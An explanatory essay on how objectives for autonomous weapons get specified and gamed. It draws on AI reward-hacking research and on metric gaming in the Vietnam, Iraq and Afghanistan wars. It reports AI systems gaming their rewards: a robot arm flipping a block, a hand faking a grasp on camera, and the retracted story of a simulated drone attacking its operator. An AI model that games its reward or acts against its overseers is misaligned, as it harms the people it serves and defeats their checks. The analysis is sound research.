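# Specifying objectives for lethal autonomous systems and the risk of proxy gaming

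## What a weapon is told to do and what its commander wants

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person chooses when and where to activate it, and it attacks when its sensors detect something nearby that matches its target description. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence, and some are crude. Examples include land mines, the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, and arguably the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. A recent example is the V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in Ukraine in February 2025 and reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link.

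The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and so does the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon's wording, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly covers weapons whose operators can override them. A weapon can therefore be autonomous even if a human can veto its actions by stopping an attack or recalling it. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator has to select the target or group of targets. In practice the distinction is blurry. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes an American drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly leaves the final decision to attack with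 its operator, which makes it semi-autonomous by policy rather than by engineering. Diplomats have not agreed on a definition. In November 2026 states at the United Nations agreed to more talks on these weapons but left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Every autonomous weapon works toward an objective, which is what its makers and users have set it to achieve, as they actually wrote it down or score it. A commander may want a valley made safe for the people who live in it, but the weapon gets a list of radar frequencies, or a box on a map and a picture of a truck, or a scoring rule. The objective leaves out anything the commander wanted that nobody wrote down.

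### "Neutralize the threat"

Soldiers often get three-word orders like this one and can usually carry them out because they understand much that the words leave out. An engineer putting the same order into a form a machine can act on must supply all of that in advance.

The first question is who or what counts as a threat. Under the legal principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Missiles, military radars and warships are easy to classify because they are military by nature. A farmhouse is harder because its status can change while its shape stays the same. It becomes a military objective when a machine-gun team moves in and may stop being one when the team leaves. Groups are also hard to classify. Just Security's article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular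 formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is then unclear whether a lone tank in the same area is still part of the threat the commander had in mind, and the commander would probably want the drones to ask before attacking it.

A threat can also end without being destroyed. The law forbids attacking anyone who has clearly surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers who run away usually remain lawful targets, but a commander who only wanted a hill cleared has what she wanted once they run, and may prefer to save the ammunition. So when to stop "neutralizing" a target depends on what the order was for. The ICRC stresses how quickly a person's status can change before a strike. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly when or whom it will hit, and so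 has to foresee such changes for every possible strike, over the whole area and time that the weapon is active.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule gives no figure for "excessive", and the balance changes with circumstances. Destroying a bridge with six civilians nearby may bring a large military advantage the night before an offensive and none the morning after a ceasefire. An engineer can write in a figure, such as a maximum number of civilians harmed per strike, but it holds only for the circumstances the engineer had in mind. The ICRC holds that distinction, proportionality and the duty to take precautions all presuppose human judgement of the particular context, and that people cannot delegate that judgement to machine processes.

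Finally, the best response to a threat may be to hold fire. Rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force, are often narrower than the law. A commander may forbid a lawful shot because it would give away a position or wreck a negotiation, or because a courier left alive will lead to someone more important. An objective that rewards strikes leaves out these reasons. A weapon given that objective gains nothing by holding fire and loses points when a strike is vetoed, which is the incentive behind the retracted 2023 story of a simulated drone that attacked its own operator.

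Most autonomous weapons now in service avoid these questions. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use them against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. A system that intercepts missiles, for example, does not need to recognize surrender. The difficulty grows as militaries loosen these limits, which the ICRC says they are doing by widening the range of targets and situations and by using more AI in choosing targets.

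### From an order to a number

Engineers can build a weapon's behaviour in two main ways. A rule-based weapon acts on conditions they wrote, such as a match with a stored radar signal. The pattern of radar, heat, sound, shape or behaviour by which it recognises a target is called a sensor signature. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training instead. The kind of training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error and makes behaviour that earns reward more likely. A reward function scores the agent's behaviour, and training increases that score. The result is a policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action it could take.

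*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that moves a mug to distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which here means the mug in its new place, reasonably soon, with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer puts into the system, perhaps a formula that penalizes slowness and coming too near other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Rudner and Toner argue that for all but the simplest tasks, the design specification is only a simplified proxy for the ideal one.

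A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the outcome they really want. Even careful designers use proxies when that outcome is too rare to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their builders, discusses the computer game NetHack, where winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent with no other reward learns nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning in this way is called reward shaping. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the upper levels and repeatedly killed monsters, making no progress toward the amulet. Victory in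 war is also rare, comes late and is hard to trace to any single action, so armies use intermediate measures too, such as the body counts American commanders kept in Vietnam.

Proxy gaming is raising a proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the outcome it stands for. It can occur without a computer, as in Rudner and Toner's example of a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin hid its trash in a corner of the pool and tore off small pieces, exchanging each for a fish. The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

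Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is proxy gaming by an AI system that satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking was harder, so the arm flipped the red block over, which also raised its bottom face.

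Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an agent trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. The reward was well specified, but the agent had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Both goals had led to the same behavior throughout training.

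The difference matters for a weapon because the two failures call for different checks. Someone who reads the scoring rule carefully may notice that an upside-down block would score, but reading the rule would not have revealed the problem with the coin. The usual engineering improvements don't remove either problem. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a more powerful learning method may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. CNAS likewise points out that if a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them.

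### When is it safe to maximise a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this worry into mathematics. Write *J*(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average, adding up over time. Each policy then has two values, one under the proxy and one under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. In symbols, there are two available policies π and π′ such that

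*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

To illustrate the definition, suppose a commander wants the enemy's rocket launchers destroyed. The proxy gives the weapon 1 point for each object it strikes that looks like a launcher. The true values, which nobody has written into the weapon, are +1 for a launcher, −0.1 for a decoy (a wasted munition) and −50 for a bus. Policy A checks each target before it fires, while Policy B fires at anything shaped roughly like a launcher.

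| | Launchers hit | Decoys hit | Buses hit | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Policy B | 6 | 20 | 2 | 28 | 6 − 2 − 100 = −96 |

Moving from A to B more than triples the score but turns a success into a disaster, so the proxy is hackable. The buses make the result horrible, but the proxy would be hackable without them. With no bus on the road, B would be worth 4, half as much as A, because it uses munitions on plywood. The true value also falls if the weapon follows B only some of the time. If it follows B on a fraction *p* of its missions and A on the rest, its average score is 8 + 20*p* and its average true value is 8 − 104*p*. When it follows B on one mission in thirteen, the average true value is zero, but an officer watching the score would see a modest improvement from 8 to about 9.5.

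(The figure of −50 is arbitrary. Some readers will object that a bus full of people does not belong on one scale with a rocket launcher at all. Skalse and colleagues note that scholars have made this objection to reward functions in general. If it is right, even the "true" column is a simplification.)

A proxy that leaves out some distinctions but never reverses the true ranking of fixed choices can still be hacked when policies mix those choices. In another invented encounter, the weapon can hit a launcher, hold fire, or hit a bus. The true values are 1, 0 and −50. The proxy counts only launchers, so it assigns the three choices 1, 0 and 0. It treats holding fire and hitting the bus as equal, but it never reverses the true order of any two choices. A policy that hits the launcher one time in ten and the bus nine times in ten scores 0.1 on the proxy, higher than the 0 for holding fire, but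 its true value is −44.9. A weapon that cannot reliably tell launchers from buses produces such mixtures whether or not anyone wrote randomness into it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing in each situation, times the reward for doing it there. So if the proxy scores two policies equally but the true reward does not, some small change of policy can always make the proxy favor the worse one. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or if the proxy and the true reward rank all the policies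 in exactly the same order. The condition holds for the set of all policies that may use chance, the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best possible score, and the set of policies that are nearly free of chance, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by considering only good policies or only fairly predictable ones.

The result is different for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, then for any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable even though it does not rank the policies identically. But this does not make any given proxy safe. Counting launcher-like objects, for example, fails on the finite set of policies A and B.

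Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that has three equally important rooms to clean. If its reward covers two of the rooms, the proxy is unhackable. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two would be better. Roughly, a designer may leave things out as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in. A reward for striking launchers that leaves out the buses is unlikely to pass this test.

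The theorem has limits that matter to a weapon designer. It applies only to settings with finitely many situations and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the present situation and action. More importantly, it uses a very strict definition, which the researchers who proposed it call arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find any of the policies that cause trouble, and "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." In an experiment they cite, Pan and colleagues trained on faulty proxies in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the earlier definition clearly too restrictive and offer another. They start from a reference policy, an ordinary way of doing the task, under which the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. In the formal version restated in *Repairing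 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

The launcher-counting proxy still fails under the looser definition. Under policy A, taken here as the reference, every strike earns one point and is worth one point, so the proxy matches the true value exactly, which would persuade a commander to trust the score. But if B is the policy that scores highest on the proxy, optimizing the proxy leads to a result worth 104 less than A. The critics have shown that the theorem alone is not enough to reject a proxy. A designer who wants to defend one must still address which policies the weapon can adopt or how strongly training optimizes the score, and most remedies for weapons work on one or the other.

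### Why war makes it harder

An enemy, unlike a Lego block, can try to deceive the system. In the invented example, the enemy placed the twenty decoys and the scoring rule awards a point for each one, so the weapon's score rises when the deception works. In the earlier edition of its paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor), unforeseen interactions with other weapons and deliberate countermeasures, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Learned agents face a further problem because an enemy who changes tactics changes the conditions. CNAS describes conflict in terms of friction, deception and rapid change, and expects it to produce situations unlike those in training. If an agent had learned to "go right", that would finally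 become apparent in those situations.

Feedback is also poor. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers noticed and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. An analyst who looks at overhead video of a burning vehicle has about as good a view as those judges, and often can't check from another angle whether it was a launcher or whether anyone was near it. If the strike is assessed with the same sensor that was used to choose the target, the assessment will tend to repeat the original mistake and record it as a success. The effects that matter most to a campaign, such as whether a village turns against the army that bombed it, take months to appear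 and have many causes. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications whose effects are this slow to appear, which tests do not reveal.

A weapon's mistakes can't be undone. Researchers usually fix a bad reward function by watching it fail and writing a better one. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for every new image on the screen, to make it explore the world of the game Pokémon Red. It stopped in the first town, where the animated water and flowers kept earning it rewards. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on. The fix took one failed run, which harmed no one. If a weapon's objective is corrected this way in the field, each failure may kill people.

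One counterargument is that delay also leads to deaths. According to the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by CNAS, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That may be true of software that drafts reports, where someone can correct an error the next day. It is much harder to accept for a weapon whose errors nobody can correct, unless the failures show up in a simulator first. Simulators catch many of these failures, but a simulated enemy uses only the tricks its programmers thought of.

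## Body counts in the Vietnam War

The US Army in Vietnam gamed its own proxy, even though soldiers can usually fill in what an order leaves out. American combat units arrived in South Vietnam in 1965 to fight North Vietnamese regular troops and the Viet Cong, who were southern communist insurgents. Many of these insurgents fought part-time and lived in their own villages. According to *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017), the ultimate American objective was a stable non-communist state that could survive without massive American help. Commanders could not measure progress toward that objective from one month to the next.

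Progress had been easier to measure in earlier wars. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where commanders could judge progress by the ground they had gained, even if for a few weeks they measured it in hedgerows. They also counted dead and captured Germans, but territory was the most visible measure. Vietnam had no clear front lines, and holding ground no longer indicated success, but commanders could still count the dead.

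Counting bodies also suited the strategy. American leaders assumed that the communists had a "breaking point", a level of punishment at which they would give up, at least for a time. In *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, Mueller (1980) considers this a reasonable mistake, since North Vietnam could stop fighting in the south without losing its own state. The related military target was the crossover point, at which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. In Honolulu in February 1966, the secretaries of defense and state gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, the goal of reaching this point. They also told him to bring more of the population into secure areas, but Daddis writes that Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first.

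*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) reports that official statistics showed the enemy had passed the crossover point in December 1966. American troops fought on for six more years. One reason to distrust the statistic is that it compares enemy losses with recruitment, and both numbers are large and uncertain, so a modest error in either can reverse the result. In a made-up example, the enemy recruits 7,000 fighters a month and loses 6,000, so its army grows by 1,000 a month. If the body count is 20 percent too high, headquarters records 7,200 losses and concludes that the enemy's army is shrinking.

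*A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) finds that the Americans' larger error was to vastly underestimate the losses the enemy was prepared to take. They also underestimated how far the enemy could control those losses by choosing when not to fight.

### From the patrol to headquarters

A count often began after a firefight, when a platoon searched the ground and decided which of the dead had been fighters. The soldiers often could not tell a part-time guerrilla from a farmer without help from local people. Robert Gard, a retired general whom Askonas quotes, observed that when body count is the measure of success, there is a tendency to count every body as an enemy soldier. In areas the Americans designated free-fire zones, the rules let troops fire on anyone, which made it even easier to count a dead farmer as an enemy.

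Artillery and aircraft also killed many people whose bodies no American saw. Mueller cites a message in which the US embassy asked how anyone could learn whether people had been inside the buildings and boats that shells and bombs destroyed by the hundreds every day. This uncertainty could make the count too low as well as too high. The enemy also made great efforts to hide its dead, which could lower the count.

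As reports moved up the chain of command, the same body could enter the total twice. Command posts in the rear kept "box scores" on large chalkboards, and units with high scores could expect medals, promotions and time off from field duty. An officer who suspected that a subordinate's figure was too high therefore had little reason to reduce it. Headquarters in Saigon then added an allowance for wounded fighters who had presumably died later. The resulting total combined this allowance with platoon leaders' guesses about bomb craters.

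In March 1968 American soldiers massacred civilians in the village of My Lai. Their brigade, the 11th Infantry, claimed 128 enemy dead, and Westmoreland issued it a special commendation. The reporting system had recorded a war crime as a success, and nobody above the brigade could have discovered the error from the body count.

### How far off was the count?

The official American total for communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765. Mueller thinks this was probably a considerable overestimate, but the size of the error is hard to establish. One study compared the body count for 1966 with 70 captured enemy documents and confirmed it to within 1.8 percent. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office then reviewed the same documents and concluded that the count was at least 30 percent too high. Askonas thinks the estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, partly because more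 of the counted deaths came from artillery and bombing than from small patrols, and assessments of bombardment were more cautious. That view is hard to reconcile with the embassy's message.

The generals who ran the war were mostly sceptical of the body count. In September 1974 Douglas Kinnard, who had served as an officer in the war, sent a questionnaire to the 173 Army generals who had held command positions in Vietnam, and about two-thirds replied. Of those, 61 percent called the body count "often inflated", 26 percent called it accurate "within reason" and only 3 percent thought it too low. Mueller points out that the wording was unfortunate. A general could believe both that the count was often inflated and that it was accurate within reason, and "often inflated" does not specify by how much. Still, these men had little to gain by criticising figures that their own commands had produced.

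A second source is the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), which the Army's chief of staff ordered during the war. The researchers collected questionnaires from 415 officers and held group discussions with about 250. Officers of different ranks and branches gave similar descriptions of an ambitious commander who held his post briefly, was "engulfed in producing statistical results" and was determined to report good news to his superiors. The researchers called inaccurate reporting rampant throughout the Army and named the body count among the areas where reported accomplishments exceeded real ones.

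The researchers also stated that they had not drawn a statistical sample. Many participants were rising officers the Army had selected for advanced schooling. The researchers recorded what these officers believed without checking any particular report. The study's design was also somewhat leading, because the form on which discussion leaders rated each group's concerns already listed the claim that indicators such as body count "tempt officers to cheat." The study is good evidence that officers widely distrusted the Army's numbers, but it can't show how many of the reported deaths were invented.

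Soldiers may have killed people to raise the count, which would be worse than falsifying it. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the count encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation, according to a history that Dell and Querubin cite. This argument concerns motive and doesn't show how often such killings happened.

### What headquarters measured and what the field rewarded

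According to Daddis, the usual account that the Army counted bodies because it had nothing else to go by is an inaccurate simplification. Askonas, who relies on a later book by Daddis, writes that headquarters in Saigon collected more than 180 metrics, on subjects ranging from the training of South Vietnamese troops to public opinion, and that Westmoreland knew the body count had limits. The problem was that nobody in Saigon had a strategy clear enough to determine which metrics mattered.

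Askonas accepts this account but argues that the damage occurred lower in the chain of command. Officers in Vietnam generally held field commands for six or twelve months. Building roads or winning support for the government takes much longer, so the body count was the one number an officer could reliably raise to impress his superiors before he left. The Army judged people by counts that they collected themselves. Askonas argues that the same figures would have remained a valuable measure of progress if headquarters had gathered them in total secrecy.

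His most striking example is Operation Speedy Express, in which the 9th Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Some weapons were no doubt lost or carried away, but the ratio is hard to explain if nearly all the dead were armed. American officials responsible for pacification (the effort to secure villages and win their loyalty) were furious because the operation undid years of their work, but the Army promoted Ewell and gave him a higher command.

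Daddis can be right that headquarters tracked many metrics, and the critics can still be right that units pursued body counts. An army can track 180 metrics and still pursue only one if officers' careers depend on it. Similarly, an engineer who displays ten safety measures on a screen does not change what a machine does unless those measures also affect its reward function.

According to Dell and Querubin, the Army preferred to measure body count, ammunition used and the ratio of enemy to American deaths, while the Air Force counted sorties and tons of bombs. The Marines stationed small units in villages, built schools and clinics, and mostly measured that work. Dell and Querubin compared neighboring hamlets on either side of the boundary between a Marine region and an Army region. The Viet Cong attacked less often on the Marine side, and people there expressed warmer attitudes toward the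 Americans and the South Vietnamese government. However, the two services differed in their whole approach, so the comparison can't show how much of this was due to the metrics.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975, Kerr (1995) argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company hoped for accurate payments but measured accuracy by complaints. Customers rarely complain about receiving too much, so its clerks learned to pay when in doubt.

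Kerr's example from Vietnam concerns how long soldiers served and does not mention body counts. An American soldier in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so he had a reason to help win it, while a soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour ended, whether or not anyone was winning. Kerr thinks bad reward systems sometimes come from good motives, such as the wish to spread the risks of military service fairly. He also blames managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, which fits the body count better. These are simple numbers that work in predictable parts of an organization but divert effort when used in other parts.

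The wish to go home does not fully explain why soldiers fought in the Second World War. One rifleman's effort would not have ended the war a day sooner, so a purely selfish soldier would have let others clear the trenches. Kerr partly answers this objection by considering what happened to men who disobeyed. In Vietnam, he writes, a mutineer was more likely to get a rest than a punishment. But patriotism, loyalty to comrades and fear of a court-martial must explain much of what Kerr attributes to the wish to go home.

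### When is an informative metric safe?

Blanken and Lepore turned Kerr's contrast into a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose actions it cannot fully observe. The principal is the political and military leadership in Washington, and the agent is the force in the field. Most such models address the risk that the agent will be lazy. Blanken and Lepore instead assume that the force makes its full effort, and examine only where it directs that effort. Rewards such as medals and promotions are small, but they are enough to influence that choice.

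An agent can be an aligned force, which understands what its leaders want and pursues it regardless of the metric, or a metric-chasing force, which does whatever raises the metric. A force chases the metric either because it has other interests or because it cannot see how its actions serve the real goal. Both types know more about the local situation than their leaders do.

In the simplest example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the force can attack directly or indirectly. The leaders see only the metric, not the enemy's strength, the choice of attack or the true value of the result. They will end the war once they are sure that the true value is at least 10.

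| Enemy | Attack | True value | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Metric 2 works very well with an aligned force. That force attacks a weak enemy directly, which scores 0, and a strong one indirectly, which scores 1, so the leaders can tell from the score whether they have won. A metric-chasing force attacks a weak enemy indirectly and a strong one directly, because the wrong attack always scores higher. The leaders can still work out how strong the enemy is if they know which kind of force they have, but the war never ends.

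Metric 1 has the reverse fault. Even a force that chases the metric chooses the right attack. But victory over a weak enemy and a middling result against a strong one both score 1, so the leaders never learn that they have won. Metric 3 is a compromise that rewards victory over a weak enemy and lets the leaders recognize it, but gives a force that chases the metric no reason to choose the better attack against a strong enemy.

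How informative a metric is and how well it steers are therefore separate properties, and leaders have to decide how much to invest in each. Blanken and Lepore write the leaders' expected payoff as

*U*(*x*, *y*) = *μ*[*V*<sub>0</sub> − *Φ*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)] + (1 − *μ*)[*V*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) − *Φ*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*)] − *C*(*x* + *y*).

Here *x* is how informative the metric is, *y* is how good its incentives are, *μ* is the probability the leaders assign to having an aligned force, and *C* is the cost of building the metric. For an aligned force, *V*<sub>0</sub> is the immediate result and *Φ*<sub>0</sub> is the future cost of continued war. *V*<sub>1</sub> and *Φ*<sub>1</sub> are the same quantities for a force that chases the metric.

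The benefits of good incentives appear only in the second bracket. If the leaders are certain that the force is aligned, *μ* is 1, the bracket drops out, and they should put all their effort into information. If they know that the force is chasing the metric, *μ* is 0, and they should divide their effort so that another unit would be worth the same in either information or incentives. Blanken and Lepore prove that when the force is chasing the metric but the leaders think it may be aligned, the leaders will put too much effort into information and too little into incentives.

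They also prove that, under certain conditions, such leaders will be too optimistic. In an invented example, a brigade that divides its effort between fighting and protecting villages kills 200 enemy fighters in a month when the war is going well and 100 when it is going badly. A brigade that cares only about the count kills 300 in a good month and 200 in a bad one. If leaders receive a report of 200 and think the brigade may be working toward their real goal, they give some weight to the possibility that the month was good. They are too optimistic if the brigade is chasing the count, because the month was then bad.

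Blanken and Lepore treat the Second World War as the safe case. The Army had drafted most of its soldiers for the duration, destroying enemy forces was close to the actual goal, and the leaders knew both things. In Vietnam the goal was a stable South Vietnamese state. Killing contributed only partly to that goal and sometimes harmed it, and Washington had little idea how its forces were operating. In November 1967 Westmoreland spoke publicly of light at the end of the tunnel, and Blanken and Lepore attribute his confidence to the rising count of enemy dead. But a general trying to maintain support for a war has other reasons to sound confident. The two wars were also hand-picked, so they can only illustrate the model.

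Blanken and Lepore's model is useful mainly because it leaves out false reporting, so the corruption it describes occurs even if every count is honest. This matters for autonomous weapons because a weapon can report its kills accurately and still pursue the wrong ones. Anyone who trains a weapon by reinforcement learning should also start by assuming that *μ* is close to zero, since the training favors whatever raises the score. For such cases, Blanken and Lepore advise finding a measure that responds to the agent's choices as closely as possible to the way the ultimate goal does, across as many situations as possible. No such measure was available in Vietnam, and they saw the same difficulty in Afghanistan.

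### The hamlets that a computer scored

The US military used body counts to reward soldiers for past actions, and it used hamlet security scores to help decide where to bomb next. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam set up the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American advisers graded the security of each hamlet from A to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' subjective grades did not always match actual conditions, so the government hired a consulting firm to build a more objective system.

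Under the revised system, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly. A mainframe computer sorted most of the answers into nineteen topics and calculated a score for each topic from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). The calculation used the probability of each answer in a secure hamlet and in an insecure one. For at least one topic, these probabilities came from a survey of officers, whose estimates varied so widely that the designers dropped the extremes and averaged the rest. The computer then rounded the nineteen scores to whole numbers and combined them, a few at a time, into one overall grade. Air Force planners used that grade, among other things, when allocating bombing missions in advance.

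Dell and Querubin used the rounding to estimate the effects of the bombing. Comparing bombed hamlets with others would be misleading, because planners may have bombed places where the insurgency was already growing. The rounding, however, meant that planners saw different letter grades for practically identical hamlets. If the computer had only two topics to combine, for example, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.50 would round to 5 and 5 and receive an A, while a hamlet with 4.7 and 4.49 would round to 5 and 4 and receive a B.

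Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just above and just below these thresholds. In the following quarter, the share of months with strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold, compared with an average share of 28 percent. Dividing the difference in later outcomes by the difference in bombing gives the effect of the bombing, if the grade affected hamlets only through bombing.

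Several checks support that condition. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had been similar beforehand. Nobody in the field could have moved a hamlet across a threshold deliberately, because only the computer held the unrounded scores. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated grades but nobody circulated them, and falling below a threshold did not affect bombing. The grade also had no immediate effect on where ground troops, naval forces or aid teams went.

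The estimates below compare no bombing with the average amount of bombing between the scoring and the American withdrawal.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 | 38% |
| Armed Viet Cong presence in the hamlet | +15 | 19% |
| Attacks on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 | 16% |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | −25 | 70% |
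| All village committee posts filled | −21 | 84% |

Access to primary school also fell by 16 percentage points. Local people made up the village guerrilla squads, so the increase in squads was not merely the result of the Viet Cong moving fighters in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin think the most likely reason is anger over civilian casualties. Insurgents were hard to find from the air, and half the bombs from one common American aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target.

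One weakness is that the advisers who answered the 169 questions also supplied the main data on bombing and its results, and they may have wanted the bombing to look effective or necessary. But military records and opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers point in the same direction.

The arrangement's worst feature was a feedback loop in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. This differs from the gaming of body counts, because nobody needed to cheat or chase a reward. Even if the advisers answered every question honestly and the computer calculated the scores correctly, planners would still send aircraft to hamlets that bombing made less secure. The score was a reasonable measure of where security was poor, but planners mistakenly treated it as a guide to where bombing would help.

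These results apply only to hamlets where a small change in the grade affected whether they were bombed. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it regardless of the computer's grade, so the thresholds cannot be used to judge whether those strikes worked.

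## Measuring progress in Iraq and Afghanistan

"We don't do body counts," General Tommy Franks said in 2002, when he commanded American forces in Afghanistan. Commanders who wanted to avoid repeating Vietnam still had to find out whether they were winning. In this work, called campaign assessment, staff officers and analysts collect information and use it to advise commanders, and eventually Congress, on whether to change the strategy or move resources.

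How well a metric shows progress depends heavily on what kind of thing it measures. Moten's *Putting It All Together*, a 2025 guide to planning assessments, separates inputs (the resources that go in), activities, outputs (what the activities immediately deliver), outcomes (the changes in conditions or behavior that follow) and long-term impacts. For a power project in southern Afghanistan, the input was $775 million over fifteen years, the planned output was 51.5 megawatts of generating capacity at the Kajaki Dam, and the planned outcome was better electricity for people in Helmand and Kandahar. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR) found in a 2019 *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* that the agencies in charge had not finished the transmission system, so people in the south had not yet received the intended benefits. It also found that the agencies had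 failed to collect performance data consistently. Figures for spending or the dam's capacity alone would not have shown that the benefits had yet to reach people.

A measure can mislead because of measurement error, which would occur even if nobody's career or policy depended on the result, or because of proxy gaming, in which people change their behavior to improve the number. The Vietnam body count suffered from both. In Iraq and Afghanistan, measurement error is well documented, but there is much less evidence of proxy gaming.

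### Recorded attacks

The most basic measure was the number of insurgent attacks. Troops reported incidents, and headquarters entered them in a database. According to the Associated Press' *Taliban Attacks Not Down After All* (2013), the coalition in Afghanistan counted attacks with small arms, mortars, rockets and improvised bombs, but left out bombs that troops found and cleared. The Pentagon told SIGAR that Afghan units did not always report attacks that hurt nobody. The coalition recorded 22,669 attacks in 2018, and casualties in 48 percent of them. If Afghan units left out many harmless attacks, the total is too low and the percentage is too high.

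Even a perfect count of insurgent attacks would be an ambiguous measure of progress. Attacks may fall because the insurgents are losing, or because they have taken a district and have nobody left there to fight. Attacks may rise because the government is collapsing, or because its troops have entered an area they used to avoid.

In January 2013 the coalition posted a report that Taliban attacks had fallen by 7 percent in 2012. Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, had said in December that violence was down. The report then disappeared from the coalition's website. When the Associated Press asked about it, the coalition admitted that attacks had not fallen. Its staff had left out some data from operations that Afghan forces had conducted alone. The news agency estimated from the coalition's charts that there were more than 28,000 attacks in 2011, so the error was about 2,000 attacks.

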